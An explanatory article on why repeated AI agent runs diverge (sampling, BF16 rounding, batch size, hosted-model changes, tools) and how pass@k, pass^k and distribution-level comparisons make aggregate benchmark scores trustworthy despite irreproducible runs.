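# Reproducibility of long AI agent runs, and when their aggregate scores can be trusted

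## Agent runs, scores and three meanings of "reproducibility"

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or querying a database. Developers compare agents by the share of tasks they complete in a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks. Companies use these scores to choose models, and researchers use them to judge whether a new method works. But when the same agent attempts the same task twice, the two attempts, or runs, usually diverge within the first few dozen words, and sometimes one succeeds and the other fails. Whether a score can be reliable when nobody can reproduce the runs behind it depends on what has to stay the same in a repetition, and people who call an evaluation "reproducible" mean at least three different things.

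### One run, from prompt to grade

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This process produces only text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, which some developers call a harness. The scaffold is a program that gives the model instructions and a list of tools, detects when the model has written a request to use one, carries out the request, and adds the result to the model's input.

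In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) define an agent as a model together with its scaffold. Their results show why the definition includes the scaffold, since the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two settings each, with ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The benchmark's tasks are real problem reports from open-source Python projects.

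One of the tasks is to make a small change to Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that a program can loop directly over the pages Django creates when it splits up a long list. The agent is the model Qwen3-32B in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent. The run opens with the instructions and the problem report. In its reasoning, the model restates the request and notes that it must first find the relevant code. It then requests a text search through a whole directory of Django's source. The scaffold runs the search and returns the matching lines, and the model reads them, works out where the new code belongs, and edits the file. The grader, which on this benchmark is a suite of automated tests, then scores the result, and this run passed. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*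 explains.

Everything the model can read at a given moment is its context. In nano-agent the context only grows, because the scaffold appends each new piece at the end and never trims or summarises. It cannot grow forever: every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust it. (The runs of Bjarnason and colleagues averaged about 31 tool calls.) The trajectory is the full ordered record of the run. If P is the opening prompt, G₁ the text that the model generates at the first step and R₁ the environment's reply, a run of K steps has the trajectory

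P, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂, …, G_K, R_K

joined end to end. Tool results count as part of it, since the model reads them too.

The outcome is the score that the grader gives, often just pass or fail. Anthropic instead uses "outcome" for the final state of the environment, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database after the agent says it has made one. "Trial" and "rollout" usually mean a run.

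### Temperature, seeds and a second attempt

The simplest way for software to pick the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely one. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these stay the same at temperature 1 and become roughly 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. As T approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches one, which is why people use "temperature 0" and "greedy decoding" as synonyms.

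A generator computes the random draws from a starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same draws, but it gives the same text only if the probabilities are also identical. Evaluators often cannot set the seed. The hosted services used in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate in their decisions, did not let users set the temperature or the seed. Even an open model that the researchers ran themselves returned different actions for identical requests at temperature zero. This effect comes largely from tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic.

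A replicate is another run of the same agent on the same task with the same settings. The Django run had one replicate, also at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. From the 94th token, the run that passed continued with "check the Django source code", while the replicate continued with "search for the Paginator class". In the replicate, the agent searched only the file it assumed was the right one. It then inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the run failed.

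### Turning runs into a score

So the agent neither "can" nor "cannot" do the Django task. It has some probability of doing it, and the common scores are different summaries of that probability:

- pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to score Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short programs. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, which suits tasks where unit tests can identify a working program. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. But further attempts don't help a customer whose flight the agent has just cancelled by mistake. For that kind of work, *τ-bench* (Yao,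 Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated shop and airline customer service, proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

Take one task and five runs. Runs A, B and C pass; D and E fail. The estimate of pass@1 is 3/5, or 0.6. For k = 2, count pairs. Five runs make ten pairs, and in three of them (AB, AC, BC) both runs pass, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. In only one pair (DE) do both fail, so at least one run passes in nine pairs out of ten, and the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. In general, with c successes in n runs and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n,

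pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average of these values over all tasks.

Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@2 directly from the observed success rate of 0.6, as 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, gives a biased estimate. In effect, this shortcut lets the same failed run fill both places in a pair. If the agent's true success rate is 0.6, its true pass@2 is also 0.84, so the shortcut happens to give the right answer for these five runs. The bias appears only on average. Over many sets of five runs, the shortcut's estimates average about 0.79, while estimates from counting pairs average 0.84, although individual estimates vary (0.9 is one of them).

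Another mistake is to count unit tests in the pass@k formula, which needs counts of whole independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes evaluation code that does this. The code gives a single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests a pass@5 of 0.976, even though the program fails the task. A program that passes 2 of 5 tests gets a perfect 1.

You can't calculate pass^k from a benchmark's average pass@1, because it also depends on how success rates vary between tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass^2 of 50%. An agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task has the same pass@1, but its pass^2 is 25%. Real agents fall in between. In *τ-bench*, gpt-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 2% on all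 eight. Much newer models are still uneven. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 on one group of 48 tasks, which means it solved 15 tasks on all three attempts and another 11 on one or two.

### Same tokens, same outcome, same probabilities

Agent runs can be reproducible in three senses. In the strictest sense, a repeated run produces the same tokens, which Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, calls bitwise replay. In a looser sense, the task has the same outcome each time, even if the wording differs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) builds on this sense by defining reliability as success that recurs across repeated runs, and it labels a task "consistently solved" only if every run succeeds. An agent that fails every time also repeats its outcome, but it isn't reliable.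 In the third sense, the probabilities of the outcomes stay the same, so a new batch of runs gives the same success rate apart from chance variation, even if individual runs differ.

An agent can be reproducible in one of these three senses and not in the others. Suppose that on some task only one of its choices matters, which directory to search. It picks the right one with probability 0.6 and then always passes; otherwise it always fails. Two runs end the same way with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. They almost never match token for token, because a run also contains many choices of wording that don't affect the result. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of agents that probe software for security holes, gives an upper bound on the probability of a full match. If a run has L sampled decisions, and none recurs identically with probability above κ, two runs match throughout with probability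 at most κ^L. For a thousand decisions that each recur 99% of the time, this is about 4 in 100,000. The success probability is still 0.6, so two laboratories that each run the agent 1,000 times will usually both report a score within three points of 60%.

An agent's individual runs relate to its success rate much as weather relates to climate. *Earth Virtualization Engines* (2023) puts the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at two to three weeks, but climate scientists make projections for decades from now. Climate models are meant to project averages, such as Chicago's average August high over the 2030s, rather than the high on 15 August 2035, according to the US government explainer *Why should I trust scientists’ climate projections for 50 or 100 years*. The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007) explains that a slightly different start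 may change the day a storm arrives but leave the region's average temperature and rainfall about the same. A failed two-week forecast is therefore weak evidence against a climate projection, and no evidence for one. Similarly, the fact that an agent run cannot be repeated does not tell us whether the agent's success rate is right.

Verma measured the gap between these demands on a simpler task, school mathematics questions that a model answers in one go. The only change between runs was whether the engine used prefix caching, which reuses computation when prompts share an opening. Under greedy decoding, the text changed on 47% of questions for the model Qwen3-8B. About 1.5% of the answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right, so accuracy changed by only a tenth of a percentage point. The effects on answers and accuracy shouldn't be assumed to stay this small in agent runs,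 which have far more steps where a changed word can cause errors.

Runs can also repeat exactly while their score does not reflect how the agent performs in use. If the coin-like agent runs on a perfectly repeatable engine with greedy decoding, it makes the likelier choice every time, so it produces identical output and scores 100% on every repetition. Users who run it with sampling on will see it fail four times in ten. Temperature can also change the scores of real agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks in nano-agent at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) conclude from similar evidence that engineers should aim for stable output distributions from language models, not identical output. They are right that a greedy score does not describe a sampling agent,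 but an exactly repeatable engine can also sample. Recording the seed makes each run repeatable, and changing it brings the variety back.

### Which demand fits which use

To find out why an agent deleted a customer's files, an investigator needs the run in which it happened. A thousand new runs would show how often the agent deletes files, but they might never repeat that particular mistake. Verma lists bug-hunting and forensic audits as the proper uses of exact replay. Such replay is difficult because the record has to cover software versions, hardware, the cache state and even the other requests the server was processing at the time.

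An investigator can learn much from a saved trajectory without rerunning the agent. Anyone can recompute every metric in *AgentFairBench* byte for byte from its released records, even though the agents' decisions can't be reproduced. But a saved record doesn't show what the agent would have done under different conditions. To find out whether it would have stopped if a tool had returned an error, for example, the investigator must restore the files and context up to that step, change the tool's reply and let the agent continue. If the agent samples its next tokens, the answer is still a probability.

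People who depend on an agent's results mostly care about the outcome. *Agentic Security* reports that two customers independently complained that a repeated scan of unchanged code gave a different number of findings. They did not care whether the agent used the same commands. Pass^k is the informative score for them, while pass@k suits a tool whose user can check several attempts and keep one that works.

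To compare two models, an evaluator needs to estimate each model's probability of solving the tasks, and exact replay does not help with that. In ten passes over the whole benchmark, DeepSWE-preview, run in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. Replaying the lowest pass token for token would have given 28.8% every time, below the ten-pass average of 31.4%.

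## How identical runs come to differ

Two replicates that start from the same prompt, model, scaffold and files can still diverge because the software samples tokens at random, the processor rounds its sums differently, a company changes the model it hosts, or the tools return different results. Evaluators can control most of these sources of variation, though doing so has drawbacks, and controlling one leaves the others in place.

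### Random draws

To sample a token, software typically gives each token a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, generates a random number, and takes the token whose share contains that number. Suppose "check" has the share from 0 to 0.6 and "search" has the share from 0.6 to 1. A random number of 0.45 gives "check", and 0.7 gives "search". Two runs with different random numbers will soon diverge even if everything else is identical.

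Fixing the seed takes no effort where the engine accepts one, but the same random draw can still pick a different token. A draw of 0.5999 gives "check" if that token's probability is 0.6, but "search" if rounding lowers the probability to 0.5998. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that a different order of computation can also change the sequence of random numbers.

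Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but it also changes the agent being evaluated. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored eleven points lower at temperature 0. Runs can still differ, because when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the arithmetic can change which one ranks first.

### Rounding

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number and round after every addition. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that is fast but coarse. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds any result in between to one of those two values. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043 and then 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and 0.0016, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which rounds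 down to 1 again. Unlike ordinary addition, addition with rounding is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the sum.

A model computes its probabilities from many such sums, and the errors change the text only when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one pair of outputs from the study, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware set-up, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

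In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published at NeurIPS, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming questions. They used greedy decoding and every combination of two types of GPU (the processors that run most models), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests the engine processes together). The choice among these twelve set-ups should not affect an answer. But in BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave differing outputs on more than 90% of the questions in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In FP32, a 32-bit format with far finer steps, it did so on 2.2%.

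The same model's accuracy in BF16 also varied across the twelve set-ups, with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of mathematics competition problems. The abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which a reader could mistake for the gap between the best and worst results. The figure reflects changes in hardware and batch size, not repeated runs on one machine. AIME'24 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the standard deviation was about one point.

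Yuan and colleagues also ran the models with sampling on and concluded that BF16 adds variance beyond the intended randomness, but their evidence for this is weaker. Once rounding has changed a token, the rest of the run is effectively a new random sample, so results from two set-ups also differ by ordinary sampling noise. With 16 runs on each of 30 problems, that noise alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, and the standard deviations they report for BF16 are between 0.6 and 1.7. With 64 runs per problem, one of the four models varied more in FP32 than in BF16.

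Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each layer to FP32 just before use. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged.

Higher numerical precision makes swapped tokens rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two most likely tokens across 2.6 million generated tokens. They used nats, a logarithmic unit in which a gap of 0.1 means the first token is about 1.1 times as likely as the second. About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 nats, and about one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. The share of near-ties shrinks roughly in proportion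 to the gap, so errors a tenth of the size swap about a tenth as many tokens.

From the same data they derive how the chance of a difference grows with the length of the text. Call the gap g, and let Δ be the amount by which it changes when the model moves to another type of GPU. A token can change only where Δ is larger than g and acts against the leading token, which it does half the time:

p = ½ · E[P(g < |Δ|)]

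chance that two outputs of L tokens differ = 1 − (1 − p)^L

E is the average over the changes Δ. In BF16 the median change was 0.063 nats, and in a typical model tested, one position in 160 had a gap smaller than that. If every change were 0.063 nats, p would be about 0.3%, and the chance that the text differs would be about 27% after 100 tokens, 79% after 500 and 96% after 1,000. The formula treats gaps and changes as independent, and its predictions tended to be too high, typically by half. It gives the chance that the text differs, not the chance that the answer does.

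### Batch size and server load

Rounding makes runs differ only when the order of the additions changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis from an AI company, rejects the common explanation that, in the ordinary use of language models, this order changes because a GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable times. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the change to the scheduling of parallel threads. However, a model's forward pass, the computation that produces the next token's probabilities, normally contains no operation whose order depends on which core finishes first. When the company's engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

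The batch size does change the order of addition. The forward pass consists of kernels, which are GPU programs for single operations such as multiplying two matrices. With a large batch, each core can add up whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each long sum among several cores and combines the parts. This groups the terms differently, which changes the last digits of the result. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If every user sent the same requests at the same times, the server would return exactly the same text, but no single user can arrange that. The results of Yuan and colleagues also fit this account, since they deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware.

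To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most of the versions must have diverged later, because those 992 answers still ended up in dozens of versions.

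The engineers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up a request's terms in the same order regardless of how many other requests there are, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was the hardest to change because its sums grow with the context. A standard kernel might split a context of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 to use four cores, and into a different number of pieces when more cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256 tokens, so it splits the same context into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The order must also stay the same when the engine processes a prompt in several parts or reuses earlier work, as in Verma's test of prefix caching.

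Fixed orders waste some of the GPU's capacity. A test of 1,000 short outputs took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the engineers had done little to optimise the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source engine SGLang has since built on this work. vLLM, the engine in the original test, now offers fixed orders as a setting that users have to switch on, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*.

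*LLM-42* (2026) reports an overhead of up to 56% for SGLang's deterministic mode. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it against a computation with a fixed order, and redoing the tokens that don't match. Only requests that need exact repetition are checked, so the method adds little overhead when there are few of them. In an evaluation, however, every request may need exact repetition. *CoRun* (2026), which presents a competing system, found that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels in that case.

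Batch-invariant kernels repeat a result on one type of GPU, but another type may round differently. Cooper and colleagues compared three generations of NVIDIA GPUs under greedy decoding in ordinary BF16. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems had a different output on at least one GPU. Their ReproFuse kernels fix the order of addition across all three generations and avoid the GPU's specialised multiplication units, which round differently from one generation to the next. With ReproFuse, the outputs matched on every problem in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the output of one problem differed because the attention kernel was still the standard one, but the final answer was the same. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. These tests used small models on a single GPU each, while the largest models need many GPUs that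 exchange partial sums.

### Models behind a hosted service

Evaluators who use a model through a hosted service can't install any of these kernels. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on vLLM themselves, but they used Devstral-2 through the hosted service of its developer, Mistral, where they couldn't control batch sizes or hardware.

A provider can also replace the model's weights, compress them into a smaller number format, update the engine or edit hidden instructions, all without changing the model's name. If this happens halfway through an evaluation, the early and late runs come from different agents, and their average may not describe either one. Some providers offer dated versions of a model, which users can request by full name at no extra charge. But providers usually promise only that a dated version will keep the same weights, not the same hardware or engine,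 and they retire old versions. Running an open model on one's own machines gives full control, but it requires paying for the machines and isn't possible for models whose weights are secret.

An evaluator can check a hosted model for changes by sending it the same prompts every day. Comparing the text word for word would raise constant false alarms, judging by the 80 versions of the Feynman answer, so the evaluator has to compare how often different outputs occur. Even these frequencies can shift with the server's load when two tokens are nearly tied. An evaluator comparing two scaffolds on the same hosted model is better protected by alternating their runs, so that any change affects both about equally.

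### Clocks, networks and tools

The prompt can change without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical runs had different prompts, and up to 37.6% of the outputs that would otherwise have matched across GPUs differed. The mismatches looked like a hardware effect. Setting the date to a fixed value solved the problem and had no drawbacks.

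An agent's tools add many more details of this kind to the context, such as file dates, the names of temporary folders and how long a test took. On a busy machine, a test that normally passes may even time out. Web searches return new pages, and an installer may fetch a package version released yesterday.

Bjarnason and colleagues mention tools and timing as possible sources of randomness, but their experiment doesn't separate their effects from those of the model's arithmetic. The point where two runs first differ can help identify the cause. The two Django runs first differed at token 94, in the model's reasoning before its first command, so a tool result can't have caused the difference.

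Evaluators usually keep tools the same across runs by using a container, a package that holds a task's files and the programs the agent needs. Pinning the container means that every run starts from the same copy, with the same software versions. Somebody has to build and store a container for each task, and the software inside becomes outdated. A container also doesn't control the clock, the network or the speed of the machine. Evaluators can set a false date and cut the network connection, but they can't cut it for tasks that require searching the web.

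For such tasks, the scaffold can save each tool request with its response and return the saved response when the same request comes again. This works as long as the agent repeats its earlier requests. In the Django example, one run searched a single file and the other a whole directory, so a recording of the first has no response for the second's request. The scaffold must then either stop or call the live tool, which brings back the uncontrolled source. Matching requests by wording alone is also unsafe, because two runs may use the same command to test different code. A saved "all tests passed" from one run could then be false for the other. A recording therefore has to track the state of the files as well as the commands.

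### From one token to a different result

A model computes each token's probabilities from the whole context, so one changed token enters the calculation of every later token. The effect is often small at first. One run may write "check the code" and the other "look at the code", and both may then issue the same command. Once the commands differ, the tools return different text and the contexts diverge further. Once the runs edit a file differently, they are also working on different programs, so even the same command can give different results.

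Bjarnason and colleagues measured where this process starts by comparing pairs of runs on the same task and recording the first position after the shared prompt at which the tokens differed. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of it trained further for programming agents; and Devstral-2, a programming model with 123 billion parameters. The two scaffolds were their own nano-agent, which none of the models could have encountered in training, and R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it. Because the setup included two scaffolds, two locally run models and one hosted model, a fault in any single component could not explain the results.

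For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference between paired runs came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it came at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. These medians cover only pairs that diverged, so they don't show how many stayed identical. In both settings, the first difference typically fell within the first 1% of the run. Temperature 0 therefore delays the split by a few dozen tokens, so the split can still affect nearly the whole run. Scores varied about as much from run to run at temperature 0 as they did with sampling on.

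The two Django runs diverged at token 94, and one succeeded while the other failed. Both searched the correct file, but Bjarnason and colleagues think the successful run did better because it searched more widely, which led it to examine the code more carefully.

One pair of runs can't establish that the difference at token 94 caused one of them to fail. Each run made many more choices after that token, and Qwen3-32B fails most of the benchmark's tasks anyway, so the failed run could have gone wrong later for an unrelated reason. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from each of the two versions of that sentence and comparing the success rates. If both versions succeeded equally often, the difference at token 94 would not explain the failure.

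Bjarnason and colleagues also claim that longer runs vary more. They first say they expect this because an early difference is more likely to change the meaning of a longer run, and later they state it as a fact. But they report no comparison of short and long runs, and their data show only that runs diverge early. The formula of Cooper and colleagues does imply that longer texts are more likely to differ somewhere, but it covers wording, not results. Outcomes could even vary less on longer tasks. For example, if an agent fails all of the longest tasks every time, its outcomes on them don't vary.

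### Are agent runs chaotic?

Bjarnason and colleagues call the growth of an early difference a butterfly effect, a term from the theory of chaos. In that theory, a system is chaotic if it stays within bounds but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, usually written λ, is the rate of this growth. If two copies of the system start a very small distance d(0) apart, their distance after t steps is approximately

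d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

A positive λ means the copies separate. With λ = 0.69, the distance doubles at every step, so a difference of one millionth reaches 1 after about 20 steps. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays this by only ten steps, which is why better measurements of today's weather extend a forecast by so little. The definition requires that differences can be arbitrarily small, and it applies only until they grow as large as the system allows.

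Agent runs can diverge without a small difference growing into a large one. At temperature 1.0, two runs diverge by about the fifth token because their random draws differ, just as two people tossing coins soon get different sequences. A claim that agent runs are chaotic therefore has to be about deterministic runs that start nearly identical.

Two papers from 2026 report chaos of this kind inside language models. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, under greedy decoding. They very slightly changed a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, and let the model generate an answer. They then compared the text and the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer, with those from the unchanged prompt.

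In about 90% of the pairs, the two answers began with the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states often shrank. When the tokens first differed, the distance jumped to its maximum. An exponential curve generally fitted this pattern badly. Jaca and colleagues write that the discreteness of tokens "prevents a robust global estimate" of the largest Lyapunov exponent, and they use the number of tokens before the first difference instead. Differences between texts can't be arbitrarily small because the smallest possible difference is one token. Their data are good evidence that the model's answers are sensitive to tiny changes, but much weaker evidence for the exponential growth that the word "chaos" usually implies.

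They also tried limiting how far back the model could look. With some medium-sized windows, the changed prompt dropped out of view before it had altered any token, and the two answers never diverged. In nano-agent and R2E-Gym, a difference never drops out of view this way, because these scaffolds keep the entire history in the context. A scaffold that trims its history might sometimes remove a difference in wording, but any change the agent had already made to a file would remain.

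In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied an even shorter process, a single forward pass. They slightly changed the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and measured how much the last hidden state changed. The smallest changes were lost to rounding and had no effect. Somewhat larger changes could cause sudden jumps far out of proportion to their size, while even larger changes had a regular effect that outweighed the rounding errors. In another test, they adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost exactly tied. They then applied a fine grid of changes no larger than one part in 100 million, and the top token differed between about 16% of neighbouring points on the grid.

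This helps explain why near-ties are so fragile, though the researchers had created the tie themselves. Islam and colleagues use a condition number, which compares the size of a change in the output with the size of the change in the input. A rate of growth over time can't be defined for a forward pass, because it has a fixed number of layers. They hypothesize that numerical instability causes a significant fraction of the failures in systems of several cooperating agents.

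The two papers establish sensitivity for hidden states and, in one small model, for generated text. Neither measured a Lyapunov exponent for an agent that uses tools. It isn't clear how to define one, because the state of an agent run includes files, databases and web pages as well as the context, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two such states. For example, changing a single character in a program can be harmless or break it.

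### Different paths to the same result

Early differences between runs do not always grow until they change the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded five attempts at each task by two agents. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 49.1% of the tasks every time and failed 23.8% every time, so all five attempts had the same outcome on about 73% of the tasks. If each attempt had been independent, with the agent's average 63.5% chance of success, this would have happened on about 11% of them. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, a weaker agent, had the same outcome in all five attempts on about 63% of the tasks.

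These figures don't show how similar the successful solutions were, but the runs behind them almost certainly differed in wording from early on. Their results agree partly because any change to the program that passes the tests counts as a success, whether the agent found the faulty line with one search or with ten. Also, a bug often has only a few places where a fix makes sense, and an agent can reach them by many routes through the code.

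Feedback from tools can help an agent correct its mistakes. If an edit breaks the syntax, an agent that then runs the program sees the error message and can fix the error before the result is graded. The failed Django run ended with a syntax error still in the file. Tool results can therefore make runs diverge at one step and converge at another, and which effect is stronger depends on the task and on how carefully the agent checks its work.

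Runs can also agree because they took different routes to the same failure. If the model misinterprets the problem report, a different search command won't help. An early difference in wording can change the result only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, five attempts gave mixed results on about 27% of the benchmark.

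## Matching one run and matching the distribution of runs

A developer who tests an agent overnight on rented GPUs usually wants to know how it will behave somewhere else, such as on the hosted service that customers use during the day. The tested system is the one that produced the runs, and the reference system is the agent, inference engine and environment that the developer wants to learn about. The same runs can be good evidence about one reference system and poor evidence about another. For instance, runs that used saved web pages show fairly well how the agent would do with a fixed archive, but not on the live web.

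### What has to match

Because runs vary, the claim that two systems produce "the same run" needs a definition. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for deciding when to interrupt a failing agent, writes a run as a function of one variable, ω, that identifies a single interaction and determines everything in it, from the request to the last tool result. For an agent on a shared server, ω must include the random draws, the other requests on the server and the timing of the tools. Evaluators don't know these details in advance, so they can treat runs as random even if the mechanism is deterministic.

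Let Z_ref(ω) and Z_test(ω) be the trajectories that the reference system and the tested system produce under the same ω. There are then three ways for the systems to match:

- Trajectory-level faithfulness: Z_test(ω) = Z_ref(ω).
- Distribution-level faithfulness for trajectories: P(Z_test = τ) = P(Z_ref = τ) for every possible trajectory τ.
- Distribution-level faithfulness for outcomes: P(the tested system passes) = P(the reference system passes).

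If two systems produce the same trajectory for every ω, each trajectory has the same probability on both. If each trajectory has the same probability on both systems, so does every outcome that a grader can work out from a trajectory. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, two engines can have identical distributions but produce different runs from the same random numbers. Suppose one engine chooses the token "check" when the random number is between 0 and 0.6, the other chooses it when the number is between 0.4 and 1, and both choose "search" otherwise. Both choose "check" 60% of the time, but a draw of 0.3 produces "check" on the first engine and "search" on the second.

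Equal success rates are an even weaker match. The reference agent might always ask a customer to confirm before it cancels a flight, while the tested agent never asks. If both cancel the right flight 80% of the time, a grader that checks only the booking database gives them the same score. A benchmark average can hide even more, because a system that does ten points better on half of the tasks and ten points worse on the other half has the same average. Differences in the trajectories matter to an evaluator who wants to know what the agent costs or how often it breaks a rule, but not to one who wants only the success rate.

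### Which actions, and in what order

Evaluators need to compare trajectories to find differences that don't show in the outcome. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, measures the choice of actions separately from their order. For the choice of actions, it computes the share of each run's steps that goes to each tool and compares the two sets of shares using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the shares are equal. For order, it uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of actions into the other. It divides this number by the length of the longer sequence.

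One run might search, read, edit and then test, while another edits, tests, searches and then reads. Both use each tool once, so each tool makes up the same share of actions in both runs. Turning one sequence into the other takes four changes, the maximum for two runs of four actions. On the paper's scale, where 1 means identical, this pair would score 1 for the choice of actions and 0 for their order.

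Raj and colleagues gave two agents original and altered versions of the same tasks, with three trials for each version. In one alteration of SWE-Bench-Verified, the agent had to fetch the problem report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. With this change, the model Kimi-K2 in the scaffold OpenHands solved only about 25% of the tasks. When its runs were compared across the two versions, they scored 0.931 for the choice of actions but 0.549 for their order. GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 0.970 and 0.584. Both agents used nearly the same mix of tools in the two versions, but in a noticeably different order. These scores also include the ordinary variation between replicates, so the alteration may explain only part of the low scores for order.

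Success had also fallen in that test, so it isn't an example of runs that behave differently but score the same. Spider2-DBT, a set of 64 data-processing tasks, is a closer example. When Raj and colleagues changed details such as the order of the database columns, the agents' answers were consistently wrong, so the outcomes largely agreed. Yet the Codex agent's order score was only about 0.65, and the OpenHands agent's was 0.43. With shuffled column headers, the Codex agent's differences occurred on average about a fifth of the way through the run, when an agent is often still exploring. The OpenHands agent's occurred almost halfway through, and some of its runs still diverged late, while it was putting its results together.

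These measures are coarse because they treat every use of a given tool as the same action. Two runs that both call the editing tool look alike even if one repairs the bug and the other adds a new one. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that better measures would have to include the content of the commands.

They also propose a test of whether two sets of runs come from the same distribution of trajectories. The evaluator collects several runs under each condition and computes

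average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity across the sets

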